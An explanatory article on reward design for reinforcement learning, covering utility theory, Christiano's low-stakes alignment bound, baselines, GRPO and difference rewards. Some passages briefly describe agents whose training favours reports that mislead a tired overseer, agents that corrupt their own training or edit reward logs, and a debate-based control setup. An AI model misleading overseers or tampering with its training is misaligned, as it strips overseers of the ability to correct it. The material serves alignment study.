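# Defining rewards for AI agents from differences in utility between actions

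## Rewards, utilities and the task of defining a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring its actions. The training process gives each action a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its average reward. In a board game, the reward is easy to define: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and -1 for a loss. No such rule exists for an agent that does open-ended work for someone, so a person has to decide what reward each action deserves. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has proposed rewarding an action by how much more utility it yields than an alternative action would have. This proposal is close to much of current training practice.

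An assistant agent might handle a small firm's correspondence and purchases. Most of its decisions hardly matter, such as which of two near-identical boxes of envelopes to order, or whether to send a reminder at nine or at ten. The owner would pay perhaps one cent for the better choice. Occasionally, a supplier's message announces new bank details just before a $10,000 payment is due, and the choice between paying at once and phoning the supplier first may be worth the full $10,000. The same neural network makes both kinds of decision, even though their stakes differ by a factor of a million.

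Suppose the builder gives a reward of 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each wrong one. Of 1,000 decisions, 999 have one cent at stake and one has $10,000. An agent that gets only the $10,000 decision wrong averages 0.999. An agent that gets only that decision right averages 0.001, although its mistakes cost the firm just $9.99. A training algorithm that works correctly will favour the first agent, which loses the firm $10,000, because the builder's reward gives every decision the same weight.

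### How a reward changes a policy

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The network takes in a situation x and puts out a probability for each possible action y, and its adjustable parameters, θ for short, determine those probabilities. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the general aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a sequence of actions, where "expected" means averaged with each possibility weighted by its probability. When each situation calls for only one action, the sum shrinks to a single term. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective for that case:

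J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward, and the average is over the situations the agent meets and the actions sampled from the policy in each.

Nobody hands the algorithm a table of rewards for all possible actions, so it has to work from samples. The prototype is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The policy draws an action and the training process returns a reward. The algorithm then works out which small change in the parameters would raise the log-probability of that action fastest, and moves the parameters that way by an amount proportional to the reward:

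change in θ = (step size) × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The logarithm makes the gradient of the expected reward an average over actions drawn from the policy. The gradient is the sum over actions of R(y) ∇π(y), and because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), that sum is the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y) under the policy. Averaging the sampled steps therefore gives the direction in which expected reward rises most steeply, even though the algorithm uses only the actions that the policy drew.

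Suppose the assistant either telephones the supplier or pays at once, each with probability 0.5, and increasing a single parameter raises the odds of telephoning. Telephoning earns a reward of 3 and paying earns 1. If the policy draws "telephone", the parameter moves by 3 × 0.5 = +1.5 (leaving out the step size). If it draws "pay", the parameter moves by 1 × (-0.5) = -0.5. The average movement is 0.5 × 1.5 - 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.5, so telephoning becomes more likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) summarises the effect as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering that of actions that lead to low ones. This is true on average but not for every draw, because drawing "pay" makes paying more likely, though the parameter moves less than it does when the policy draws "telephone".

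### What a utility is

A builder can choose any number as a reward, but a utility must measure how good an outcome is, in such a way that the better of two gambles always has the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this definition its standard form in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find the numbers. One first assigns values to a bad outcome and a good one. To place a middling outcome between them, one asks a person what chance of the good outcome, with the bad one otherwise, would be exactly as attractive as the middling outcome for certain. That chance gives the middling outcome's position between the two assigned values.

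The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. These utilities mean that the walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a coin toss between the other two outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

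Now double every utility and add 3, which gives 3, 13 and 23. Taking the umbrella yields 13 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 23 = 11, so the choice stands. It has to. Probabilities sum to one, so an added constant c raises the expected utility of every action by the same c and drops out of the comparison, while a positive multiplier k only stretches the gap:

EU′(a) - EU′(b) = k × [ EU(a) - EU(b) ]

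A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can reverse the advice. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same as before, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so leaving it is now better. These utilities represent a walker with different preferences, for whom the umbrella lies only a third of the way up from "wet" to "free hands", so a 0.4 chance of free hands is enough to justify leaving it. For the original walker the umbrella lay halfway up, so a 0.4 chance was too small.

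The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. Sending a particular email has no absolute utility. The owner's utilities and a customer's have no common unit unless someone assumes one. Changing the unit means multiplying every utility by the same number. A builder who multiplied the utilities in the envelope decisions by a million but left those in the payment decisions alone would change the trade-offs between them.

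Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the average training update unchanged. If telephoning and paying had earned 13 and 11 instead of 3 and 1, the parameter would still have moved by +0.5 on average, because that average depends only on the difference of 2 between the rewards. This makes a difference in utility a natural candidate for the reward, though the fuller argument uses regret, which is how much less an agent achieved than it would have with another choice.

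Utility is also different from money, even though the assistant's stakes are in dollars. The LessWrong entry *utility function* gives the example of choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. The gamble is worth $5 more on average, but most people would still take the certain million, which fits utilities of roughly 0 for nothing, 1 for $1,000,000 and 1.2 for $2,000,010. Similarly, losing $10,000 may hurt a firm with $12,000 in the bank a good deal more than 10,000 times as much as losing one dollar. To test whether "a million times the stakes" holds in utility as well as in dollars, we can ask whether the owner would be indifferent between saving one cent for certain and removing a one-in-a-million risk of losing $10,000.

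### Why preferences do not arrive as utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for a person exactly when that person's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions. Completeness requires the person to rank any two options or consider them equally good. Transitivity requires that if the person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then they find C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble with A and C as its possible outcomes is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility, with the same probability, into two options does not change how the person ranks them.

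Real preferences don't fit most of these well. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone should be expected to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The firm's owner may be equally unable to say whether a day's delay in answering a bereaved customer is worse than a $40 overcharge. Transitivity can fail when different features stand out in different comparisons, as when a buyer judges one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks.

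The most famous trouble concerns independence, and it is worth doing in full because the contradiction is so clean. The economist Maurice Allais described it in 1953, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the prize. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 tickets for $2,400 and one ticket for nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They also choose between 34 tickets for $2,400 and 33 tickets for $2,500, with nothing on the remaining tickets, and here many of the same people go for the $2,500. Write u for utility and cancel what the two options in each pair share. The preference for the certain $2,400 then requires

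0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0)

and the preference for the 33 tickets requires

0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.34 u(2400).

No assignment of numbers satisfies both. Decision theorists disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory predicts many real choices badly, but that this alone does not settle how people ought to choose.

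People who train agents cannot wait for the dispute to end, because training requires a number for every action the policy samples, even when the owner has no view about the action or has two incompatible views. In those cases, the number is partly a decision that somebody has to make. Even an owner who satisfied all four conditions would not have a ready list of utilities. The utilities would only be implicit in how the owner would answer a very long list of questions about gambles.

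### The overseer's problem

A person's preferences don't come as a utility function that is easy to evaluate and could serve as the reward. Christiano therefore uses an overseer, which is a person, team or model that determines the reward by evaluating actions. The overseer may be the user, but Christiano thinks it is more realistic to picture a team of engineers and researchers trying to express what the user wants.

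He simplifies the problem in two ways. The agent takes a single action a, and the overseer has to produce one number, R(a), for it. Murphy calls this a contextual bandit, a setting in which the agent's earlier actions do not affect the situations it faces later. One of his examples is choosing an advertisement for a web page. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* also counts single-turn fine-tuning of language models, where the "action" is a whole written answer. The assistant fits only roughly, because an email sent today changes which replies arrive tomorrow. If training treats the email as a single action, the overseer has to include those later effects when estimating how good the email was. Christiano accepts the simplification because every difficulty with a single action also arises in longer sequences, along with new ones.

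Christiano's other simplification is that the overseer evaluates actions case by case. The reward is ordinarily a fast general formula, like the scoring of a board game, that covers every action in advance. Judging one existing email is strictly easier than writing a formula for all possible emails, but it is slow. An overseer that takes ten times as many resources to run as the agent must evaluate fewer than one action in ten, or it will use most of the resources spent on training. He hopes to solve this with learning methods that need rewards for only some actions, but it is not obvious that a handful of evaluations contains enough information for these methods to work.

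Defining a reward has two advantages over having the agent imitate a competent person. The agent can find a method that suits its own abilities, and the reward can express preferences that demonstrations don't reveal. Christiano's example is a person who builds block towers quickly and whose towers stand 99% of the time. A clumsier agent that copies the fast movements drops the tower every time. It should build slowly, but the demonstrations never show slow building. Flawless towers also don't show whether the builder would prefer a tall tower or a stable one when both are not possible.

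Christiano deliberately leaves a considerable problem out of this framing. An overseer can only reward what it can recognise. If the assistant has copied a customer letter from somebody else's website, the overseer may see only a good letter. The agent need not intend any deception, since training raises the probability of whatever scores well. If a reassuring tone in the purchase reports gets poor purchases past a tired reviewer, training will tend to produce that tone. A well-defined reward does not solve this problem, but it is still a prerequisite, because even an overseer with perfect insight into the agent would have to turn that insight into numbers.

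The builder of the assistant therefore has several choices to make, roughly in this order. The first is whether the reward should be the utility of an action or the difference in utility between that action and another, and if a difference, which other action to use. The builder then has to decide how far into the future the overseer should look when it judges an email or an order, and how it should measure the difference, since comparing two actions directly may produce less noise than scoring each alone and subtracting. The overseer also needs a unit, such as dollars or minutes of the owner's time, and a way to proceed when the owner prefers one draft to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The training has to handle both one-cent and $10,000 decisions without neglecting either. Before the assistant handles real money, somebody has to find out whether the finished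 reward produces the behaviour the owner wanted.

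## Why reward the difference in utility, and when average performance is enough

Training raises an agent's average reward, so a builder has to know when a good average is enough. Christiano (2021) argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that it is enough in low-stakes situations, which he defines as those where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour then matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. His argument also explains why a utility difference is the natural reward, because the total utility an owner loses through an agent's decisions over its working life is the sum of these differences, one for each decision.

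### The low-stakes setting in numbers

A system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. For the assistant, an input might be a supplier's email together with the firm's records, and the output a reply or an order. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at time t and is aligned at every later time. Because all later decisions are assumed to be good, U[t] measures the contribution of a single output.

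The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for an upper limit on U[t](y) - U[t](y′), the utility difference between any two outputs available at the same time. The latency k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions: the builder can train on everything up to time t before the system has to make decision t + k. The goal is a total utility within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of", and the figures below leave that multiple out.

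Suppose ρ is $10 and k is 100. The system can then do at most ρk = $1,000 of damage before retraining catches up with it, and the bound comes to:

| Decisions (T) | Total gap (ρk√T) | Gap per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $0.10 |

The total gap grows only as the square root of the number of decisions, so the gap per decision shrinks. The bound in the top row is uninformative because no decision can lose more than $10. In general, the bound is informative only when T exceeds k².

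k is the number of decisions made between updates, not the number of days. If an assistant makes 100 decisions a day for one firm and its builder retrains it every night, k is 100. If the same network serves 1,000 firms, k is 100,000 and ρk is $1 million, because every copy can repeat the same mistake until the next update.

Christiano's bound is much weaker for the payment decisions. Some of them have $10,000 at stake, so ρ is $10,000, and even at k = 100 the gap after a million decisions could be $1,000 per decision. The bound is useful only when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake, and a possible loss of $1 million before retraining is large for a small firm.

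### Why the total loss is a sum of utility differences

Regret is the utility an aligned system would have achieved minus the utility the actual system achieved. Suppose the assistant has three decisions to make, and an aligned assistant would leave the firm $100 better off. The actual assistant first orders from an expensive supplier, so the firm can now gain at most $98. Its second decision is as good as the aligned assistant's, so the maximum stays at $98. Then it sends a clumsy reply that costs the firm $5, leaving the firm $93 better off. The regret is $7, the sum of the losses from the three decisions ($2, $0 and $5).

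The same thing happens with any number of decisions. Let y[t] be the actual output at time t and y\*[t] the output an aligned model would give in the same situation. Starting the count at 1, an aligned system would have achieved U[1](y\*[1]), and the actual one achieves U[T](y[T]), so

regret = U[1](y\*[1]) - U[T](y[T])

(Christiano's post prints this subtraction the other way round, but his later steps need it in this order.) Now, U[t](y[t]) already assumes that the system is aligned from time t + 1 onwards. It therefore equals, in expectation, the value of arriving at time t + 1 and giving the aligned output there:

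U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

If we add up U[t](y\*[t]) - U[t](y[t]) over all decisions, each U[t](y[t]) cancels against the term that follows it, and only the two ends remain. Hence

regret = sum over t of ( U[t](y\*[t]) - U[t](y[t]) )

Each term compares two outputs in the situation the actual agent has reached. This makes the sum useful to an overseer, who can judge the current email without reconstructing a history in which every earlier email was different. If training keeps the average of these differences small, the agent's overall performance comes close to that of an aligned system.

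### Why training keeps the sum small, for convex losses

Suppose the overseer could compute U[t] exactly, or at least give an unbiased estimate, which may be noisy but is right on average. Christiano claims that the builder could then meet the low-stakes goal with online training, which continues while the system is in use. This training would use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of adjusting a network in small steps.

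Let θ[t] be the policy's parameters at time t, and let the loss f[t](θ) be minus the expected U[t] of an output drawn from the policy. SGD estimates the gradient of this loss, calls the estimate g[t], and moves the parameters the opposite way with step size η. If θ\* stands for the parameters of a fixed aligned policy, then by ordinary algebra

‖θ[t+1] - θ\*‖² = ‖θ[t] - θ\*‖² - 2η g[t]·(θ[t] - θ\*) + η²‖g[t]‖²

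A convex loss never lies below any of its tangents, so g[t]·(θ[t] - θ\*) in the middle term is, on average, at least f[t](θ[t]) - f[t](θ\*), which equals the expected utility that the agent lost at time t. A decision that loses utility therefore pulls the parameters towards θ\* on average, and they can only get closer by a finite distance. The last term is the error from taking noisy steps of finite size.

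Add this up over T decisions, with D for the initial distance from θ\* and G for the largest size of any g[t]. The distances cancel in the same way as the utilities did, leaving

expected regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

A small η makes the first term large, because the policy takes a long time to arrive, and a large η makes the second term large. Setting η = D/(G√T) minimizes their sum and gives a regret of at most DG√T, so the bound grows with the square root of T.

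In REINFORCE, each g[t] is a reward multiplied by the gradient of a log-probability. If those gradients are bounded, G is proportional to the largest reward, so it is proportional to ρ only when the rewards are no bigger than the differences between actions. Raw utilities can be much bigger. The firm's prospects for the year might be $80,000.00 with one box of envelopes and $80,000.01 with another. If the overseer used those figures as rewards, every step would be millions of times larger than the one-cent difference warrants. The average step would still be right, but the noise would swamp it unless the builder subtracted a common amount from both rewards.

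Christiano works through only k = 1 and thinks longer delays are basically the same. For convex losses, longer delays do less harm than his formula suggests. A builder could rotate among k separate learners, so that each handles every kth decision and finishes training on its earlier decisions before making the next. Each learner makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose about ρ√(kT). With ρ = $10, k = 100 and a million decisions, this is 10 cents per decision, compared with a dollar under his formula. His bound is still valid, but it is looser than necessary.

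### What is only a conjecture for neural networks

One step of the proof assumes that the loss is convex, which isn't true for neural networks. It isn't true even for a policy that chooses between telephoning a supplier (reward 3) and paying at once (reward 1), if a single parameter sets the odds. The average movement of that parameter is 2p(1 - p), where p is the probability of telephoning. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but about 0.002 at p = 0.001, so a policy that is almost certain of the wrong action learns 250 times more slowly than one at even odds, although it has nearly the most to gain. A convex loss would prevent this, because a large shortfall would guarantee a steep slope.

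Christiano says he can't easily prove a bound of this kind for networks, but he gives reasons to expect one. If SGD fails to find the best parameters, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so he wants to compare with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability, and that explanation would provide most of what the regret argument needs. All the experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view, and he said he would revise it if online bounds proved problematic in practice.

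One commenter on the post pointed out that the alternative to deploying a model may be something outside the class of learnable models, such as a human.

If the firm's bookkeeper spots false invoices better than any network the builder could train, a network's small regret relative to the best network is no reason to replace the bookkeeper. The owner needs to compare the network with whoever would otherwise do the work.

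The proof also assumed a fixed target θ\*, but Christiano compares the model at each moment with an aligned model of the same ability, so the target changes during training. He expects similar methods to cover a moving target. In practice, nobody can compute U[t] exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He therefore asks only that the agent do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, rather than in every sequence of events that might occur.

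### What the reward has to get right

Each term in the regret is the difference in utility between two outputs at the same time step, so adding the same constant to the utility of every possible reply to one email doesn't change the regret, just as it didn't change the average training update.

Multiplying the difference in utility by a different factor in each case can change which action the assistant learns to take. Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to query unusual invoices and can't tell which ones contain errors. Nine in ten are harmless, and querying one of these costs 30 cents in delay. One in ten contains an error, and querying it saves $4. Querying all of them therefore gains an average of 0.1 × $4 - 0.9 × $0.30 = $0.13 per invoice. But if an overseer gave +1 for each right decision and -1 for each wrong one, querying would earn an average of 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8, and the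 assistant would learn to pay the invoices without querying them.

If the assistant could tell the invoices apart perfectly, training with either reward would produce the same policy, because a positive multiplier never changes which action is best within a single decision. A common scale matters because real policies are imperfect. The same parameters are used for every decision, so an adjustment that improves some decisions can make others worse. Average-case training resolves these conflicts according to the size of the rewards.

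Noise in the reward does less harm than bias, since noise averages out over many decisions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put a term for lasting errors into the bound. Their paper, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketches how a developer might argue that an agent doing AI research is safe. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a judge's verdict determines the reward. If the trained system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, the regret is

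O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the loss it causes per decision never shrinks. With ρ = $10, k = 100 and mistakes in 1% of cases, that loss is 10 cents per decision. After a million decisions, this is small compared with the loss from slow learning, which is a dollar per decision. After 100 million, the loss from slow learning has also fallen to 10 cents, and from then on improving the reward helps more than further training.

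### Where a good average is not enough

In the low-stakes setting, a builder doesn't have to foresee every tricky case. If a supplier changes its invoice format and the assistant misreads the next 100 invoices at a cost of up to $10 each, the firm loses at most $1,000 before retraining corrects the fault. But if the unfamiliar input is a fraudster's message with new bank details, the first mistake costs $10,000, which retraining can't recover.

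Christiano's assumption therefore covers more than prices. It also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. An action that disables retraining has a very large ρ even if it involves no money, because good behaviour afterwards could not undo the damage.

Decisions that are each low-stakes can together be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do huge damage there if people could not understand the steps. On a smaller scale, an assistant could overpay a favoured supplier by $2 per order, and retraining won't stop it if the overseer keeps approving the orders.

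This led one commenter to a related objection that the agent may adapt safely to new situations, but only because all the generalising happens in the training signal. When the assistant handles its first customs form, somebody still has to know what a good customs form looks like. Christiano largely grants the point in his post. He treats getting from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core part of finding a good objective, and doesn't simply assume that models generalise correctly. The low-stakes setting makes the overseer's job smaller, because they only have to judge the cases that have come up.

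The stakes may also depend on how the builder trains the system. For example, a harmless clerical job becomes dangerous if the assistant can edit the log from which the builder computes its rewards. Christiano raised this problem in the discussion and answered that the assumption is about the task people face in the world, so a builder whose algorithm introduces high stakes has created a problem that the assumption does not remove. He conceded that this answer is imperfect, because U assumes a future that itself depends on the training procedure.

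One reader later commented under Christiano's post that low-stakes alignment was practically solved, though they expected nothing close to a formal proof. Even if this judgement is right, it helps only people whose agents work in a low-stakes setting.

The precautions that Buhl and colleagues propose show how much it takes to create a low-stakes setting. Their research agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A separate copy talks to the developers but cannot run code. The developers use debate to evaluate every action, and they retrain the models every k steps. Because the agent's paper could do harm all at once, they would use it only if it passed a further check in each of n debates. Even so, Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques, and they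 doubt that the low-stakes claim will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

Their argument depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes ten, and the agent errs in 0.1% of its actions. A run of 1,000 actions then contains one bad action on average, well below the ten needed. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the hundredth would have the same error rate. Because the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, retraining has to happen quickly enough to interrupt a bad run, and separate runs must not be able to build on one another's errors.

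An agent with an open internet connection and access to a bank account is not isolated in this way. For such agents in 2026, the low-stakes assumption holds only where somebody has limited what a single action can do. The owner of the small firm could require approval for every payment above $10, but that does not by itself bring ρ down to $10. If the owner catches 99% of bad $10,000 payments, proposing one still costs $100 in expectation. To reduce that to $10, the owner would have to catch 99.9% of them, including those that the assistant has learned to describe persuasively.

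## Choosing the action to compare against

Each term in the regret compares the agent's action with the one an aligned system would have taken. A builder who had an aligned system would use it instead of the agent, so in practice the overseer needs another action to compare against, called the reference action.

Suppose a customer complains about a late delivery, and the assistant's policy is equally likely to send reply A or reply B. Compared with no reply, A is worth $31 to the firm and B is worth $29. A standard apology would be worth $20, and the reply of an experienced clerk $45. The rewards, in dollars, then depend on the reference as follows:

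| Reference action | Its worth | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0 | 31 | 29 |
| Standard apology | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Second reply from the same policy | 31 or 29 | 0 or 2 | -2 or 0 |
| Average of many replies from the policy | 30 | 1 | -1 |
| Clerk's reply | 45 | -14 | -16 |

A earns $2 more than B on average, whichever reference the overseer uses. The choice of reference affects how much effort the comparison takes, how noisy the reward is and how easy it is to interpret.

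If an action is compared with doing nothing, a positive reward means that the action was better than leaving things alone. This is useful for optional actions, such as sending an unrequested reminder. It is less useful when the tax office is waiting for an answer, because not replying is so bad that careful and careless answers both earn large positive rewards.

A fixed default, such as the standard apology, avoids that problem, and the overseer can reuse it for every complaint of the same kind. But once the assistant writes much better replies than the default, all of its rewards are large and positive again.

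An action can be compared against a second sample from the same policy, which improves along with the agent and which nobody has to write. The overseer compares two realistic replies of similar quality, so the differences stay small. Treating the two samples as players in a game also helps when the overseer's preferences contradict each other. However, the reward for an action A depends on which second sample is drawn, and A gets zero reward if that sample is also A. Averaging over a group of samples removes most of this randomness, but somebody has to evaluate the whole group.

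When the reference is an expert's action, the average reward measures how the assistant compares with the expert. An average of -$15 means the assistant does $15 worse per complaint than the clerk, which the owner needs to know before replacing the clerk. But the clerk's time is expensive, and while the assistant is still much worse than the clerk, the rewards consist mostly of a large gap that A and B share.

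### Why the average update stays the same

Let b be the utility of the reference action. It may depend on the situation x, but not on the action y that the policy draws. Subtracting b from the reward in REINFORCE changes the average update by -b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), and that average is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof in one line:

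E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b × sum over y of ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise them all at once. A reward that every action shares therefore has no effect on the average parameter update.

Individual updates do change, and by a lot. Take two actions worth 101 and 100, and a softmax policy, which turns a numerical score for each action into probabilities. If one parameter sets the gap between the scores and the policy is at even odds, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the better action and -0.5 for the worse one. The two possible gradient samples are

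101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and 100 × (-0.5) = -50.

The samples average 0.25, which is the correct update, but half of them have the wrong sign and all of them are about 200 times too large. The builder would have to average about 40,000 samples to make the typical error as small as the update. Subtracting 100.5 from both rewards changes the samples to 0.5 × 0.5 and (-0.5) × (-0.5). Both equal 0.25, so a single sample gives the correct update.

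A second sample from the policy also works as the reference. The update is 0 if the two samples agree and 0.5 if they differ, so it again averages 0.25. The reference can be random because the proof only needs it to be independent of the action the overseer is scoring. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that each sample can have its own baseline (the usual name for the quantity subtracted), provided the baseline doesn't depend on that sample.

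An overseer can easily break this condition by thinking of an alternative only after reading the agent's action. Suppose the overseer thinks of an alternative worth 100.8 after reading the action worth 101, but only one worth 98 after reading the action worth 100. The rewards are then 0.2 and 2, and the average update is 0.5 × 0.1 - 0.5 × 1 = -0.45. The agent learns to take the worse action, even though the overseer measured both differences correctly.

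### Advantage

The 100.5 in the example is the average utility that the policy achieves. Subtracting this average gives the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows its policy from the start. The two advantages in the example are +0.5 and -0.5. If the policy improves until it takes the better action 90% of the time, V rises to 100.9 and the advantages become +0.1 and -0.9, which still differ by 1.

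*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls V the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates. This is true when the two actions are equally likely, but not in general. When the agent chooses the better action 90% of the time, subtracting V gives updates of 0.01 and 0.81, while subtracting 100.1 gives 0.09 for both actions. The difference hardly matters in practice, because both baselines vary the updates far less than using no baseline, which gives 10.1 and -90.

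Advantage also differs from the terms of the regret because Q is defined with the agent's current policy making all the later decisions, while U[t] was defined with an aligned system making them. This makes no difference for a task with only one action.

### Comparing answers within a group

Nobody knows V exactly, so a training method has to estimate it. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) contrasts this approach with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO draws a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

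A(i) = R(i) - (R(1) + … + R(G)) / G

The version of GRPO in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much weight high-stakes decisions get. A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer with the average of only the other answers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes GRPO and RLOO as commonly used methods without a critic and trains its models with both.

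Strictly speaking, GRPO's baseline violates the independence condition, because each answer's own reward is part of the average. The damage is only a constant factor. If M is the mean reward of the other answers, then

R(i) - (R(i) + (G - 1)M) / G = ((G - 1)/G) × (R(i) - M)

If four answers are worth $3, $1, $1 and $3, the group mean is $2 and the first answer's advantage is $1. Measured against the mean of the other three, $1.67, its advantage is $1.33. Including the answer in the mean therefore shrinks its advantage by a quarter. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives this shrinkage for training over several turns, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a higher learning rate makes up for it.

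A single learning rate can't correct the shrinkage when groups differ in size. If routine emails get groups of 2 and payments get groups of 16, the factors are 1/2 and 15/16, so payments count almost twice as much as they should relative to emails. Leaving each answer out of its own baseline prevents this. Dividing by the standard deviation also prevents it, because the factor cancels. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* proves that GRPO and RLOO then give the same advantages.

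When the total number of answers is fixed, larger groups give a more accurate baseline but cover fewer prompts. For example, 1,024 answers can be split into 4 for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 64. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures the error in the gradient for different group sizes on four datasets, holding the total number of answers fixed. It proposes adjusting the group size during training because large errors can make training unstable.

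*CoRPO* (2025) raises a different concern, that GRPO compares an answer with the other answers in its group and not with an absolute standard of correctness. Suppose the assistant drafts four replies to an angry customer, worth -$8, -$10, -$10 and -$12 compared with sending nothing. The group mean is -$10, so the first reply scores +$2 and becomes more likely, even though it is worse than sending nothing.

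The proof still holds in this case, so using silence as the reference wouldn't change the average update (apart from the constant factor), but it would change when the agent learns. With silence as the reference, all four replies earn negative rewards, which makes everything else more likely, including silence. With the group mean as the reference, silence becomes more likely mainly when the policy happens to sample it. If its probability is 0.1%, that happens in about one group in 250. The update is then large, but by that point the policy may have spent a long time learning to write the least bad reply.

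GRPO has another limit on long tasks. *Learning Without Critics* explains that GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage, whereas a critic can estimate V separately for each situation. If the assistant exchanges eight emails with a supplier and gets a good price, GRPO gives all eight the same credit, including the one that nearly ended the negotiation.

### When several agents share a goal

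When a large company has many assistants whose actions affect one another, rewarding each for its own results can harm the company. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six travellers driving between two towns. Two routes connect the towns, each with a narrow stretch that delays every driver by 10x when x drivers use it and a long stretch that delays them by 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

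A new road with a travel cost of 10 + x lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both long ones. If each driver minimises their own travel cost, the six drivers spread evenly over three routes and each has a cost of 92, which is higher than before the road was added.

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to reward each agent with the utility of the whole team minus what that utility would be with this agent's action replaced by a default:

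D(i) = G(all actions) - G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

G is the team's utility. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in agent i's action changes D(i) and G by the same amount. An agent can't raise its own reward without raising the team's utility. If other agents respond to the action, the second term must also use defaults in place of their responses, or it would depend on the action.

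Applied to the first driver who considers the new road, with "stay at home" as the default, the cost formulas give:

| | Old route | New road |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own cost | 83 | 81 |
| Total cost for all six drivers | 498 | 524 |
| Total cost if this driver stayed at home | 393 | 393 |
| Difference | 105 | 131 |

Taking the new road reduces the driver's travel time by 2 but increases the group's total by 26. A driver who minimises the difference therefore stays on the old route, so the arrangement in which everyone's travel time is 83 is stable.

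Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated computer networks in which routers chose paths for data packets. When each router sent its packets along the available path with the lowest cost, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher than when routers learned from difference rewards. The learning routers had only rough estimates of the costs, while the others had data on the current load at every router.

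Rewarding every agent with G itself would also align their incentives, but they would learn slowly. Suppose 1,000 assistants work for one company, and luck moves each one's daily results by about $1. The company's total then moves by about $32 a day, which hides a $1 improvement by any single assistant. Subtracting the second term removes most of the variation that the other 999 cause.

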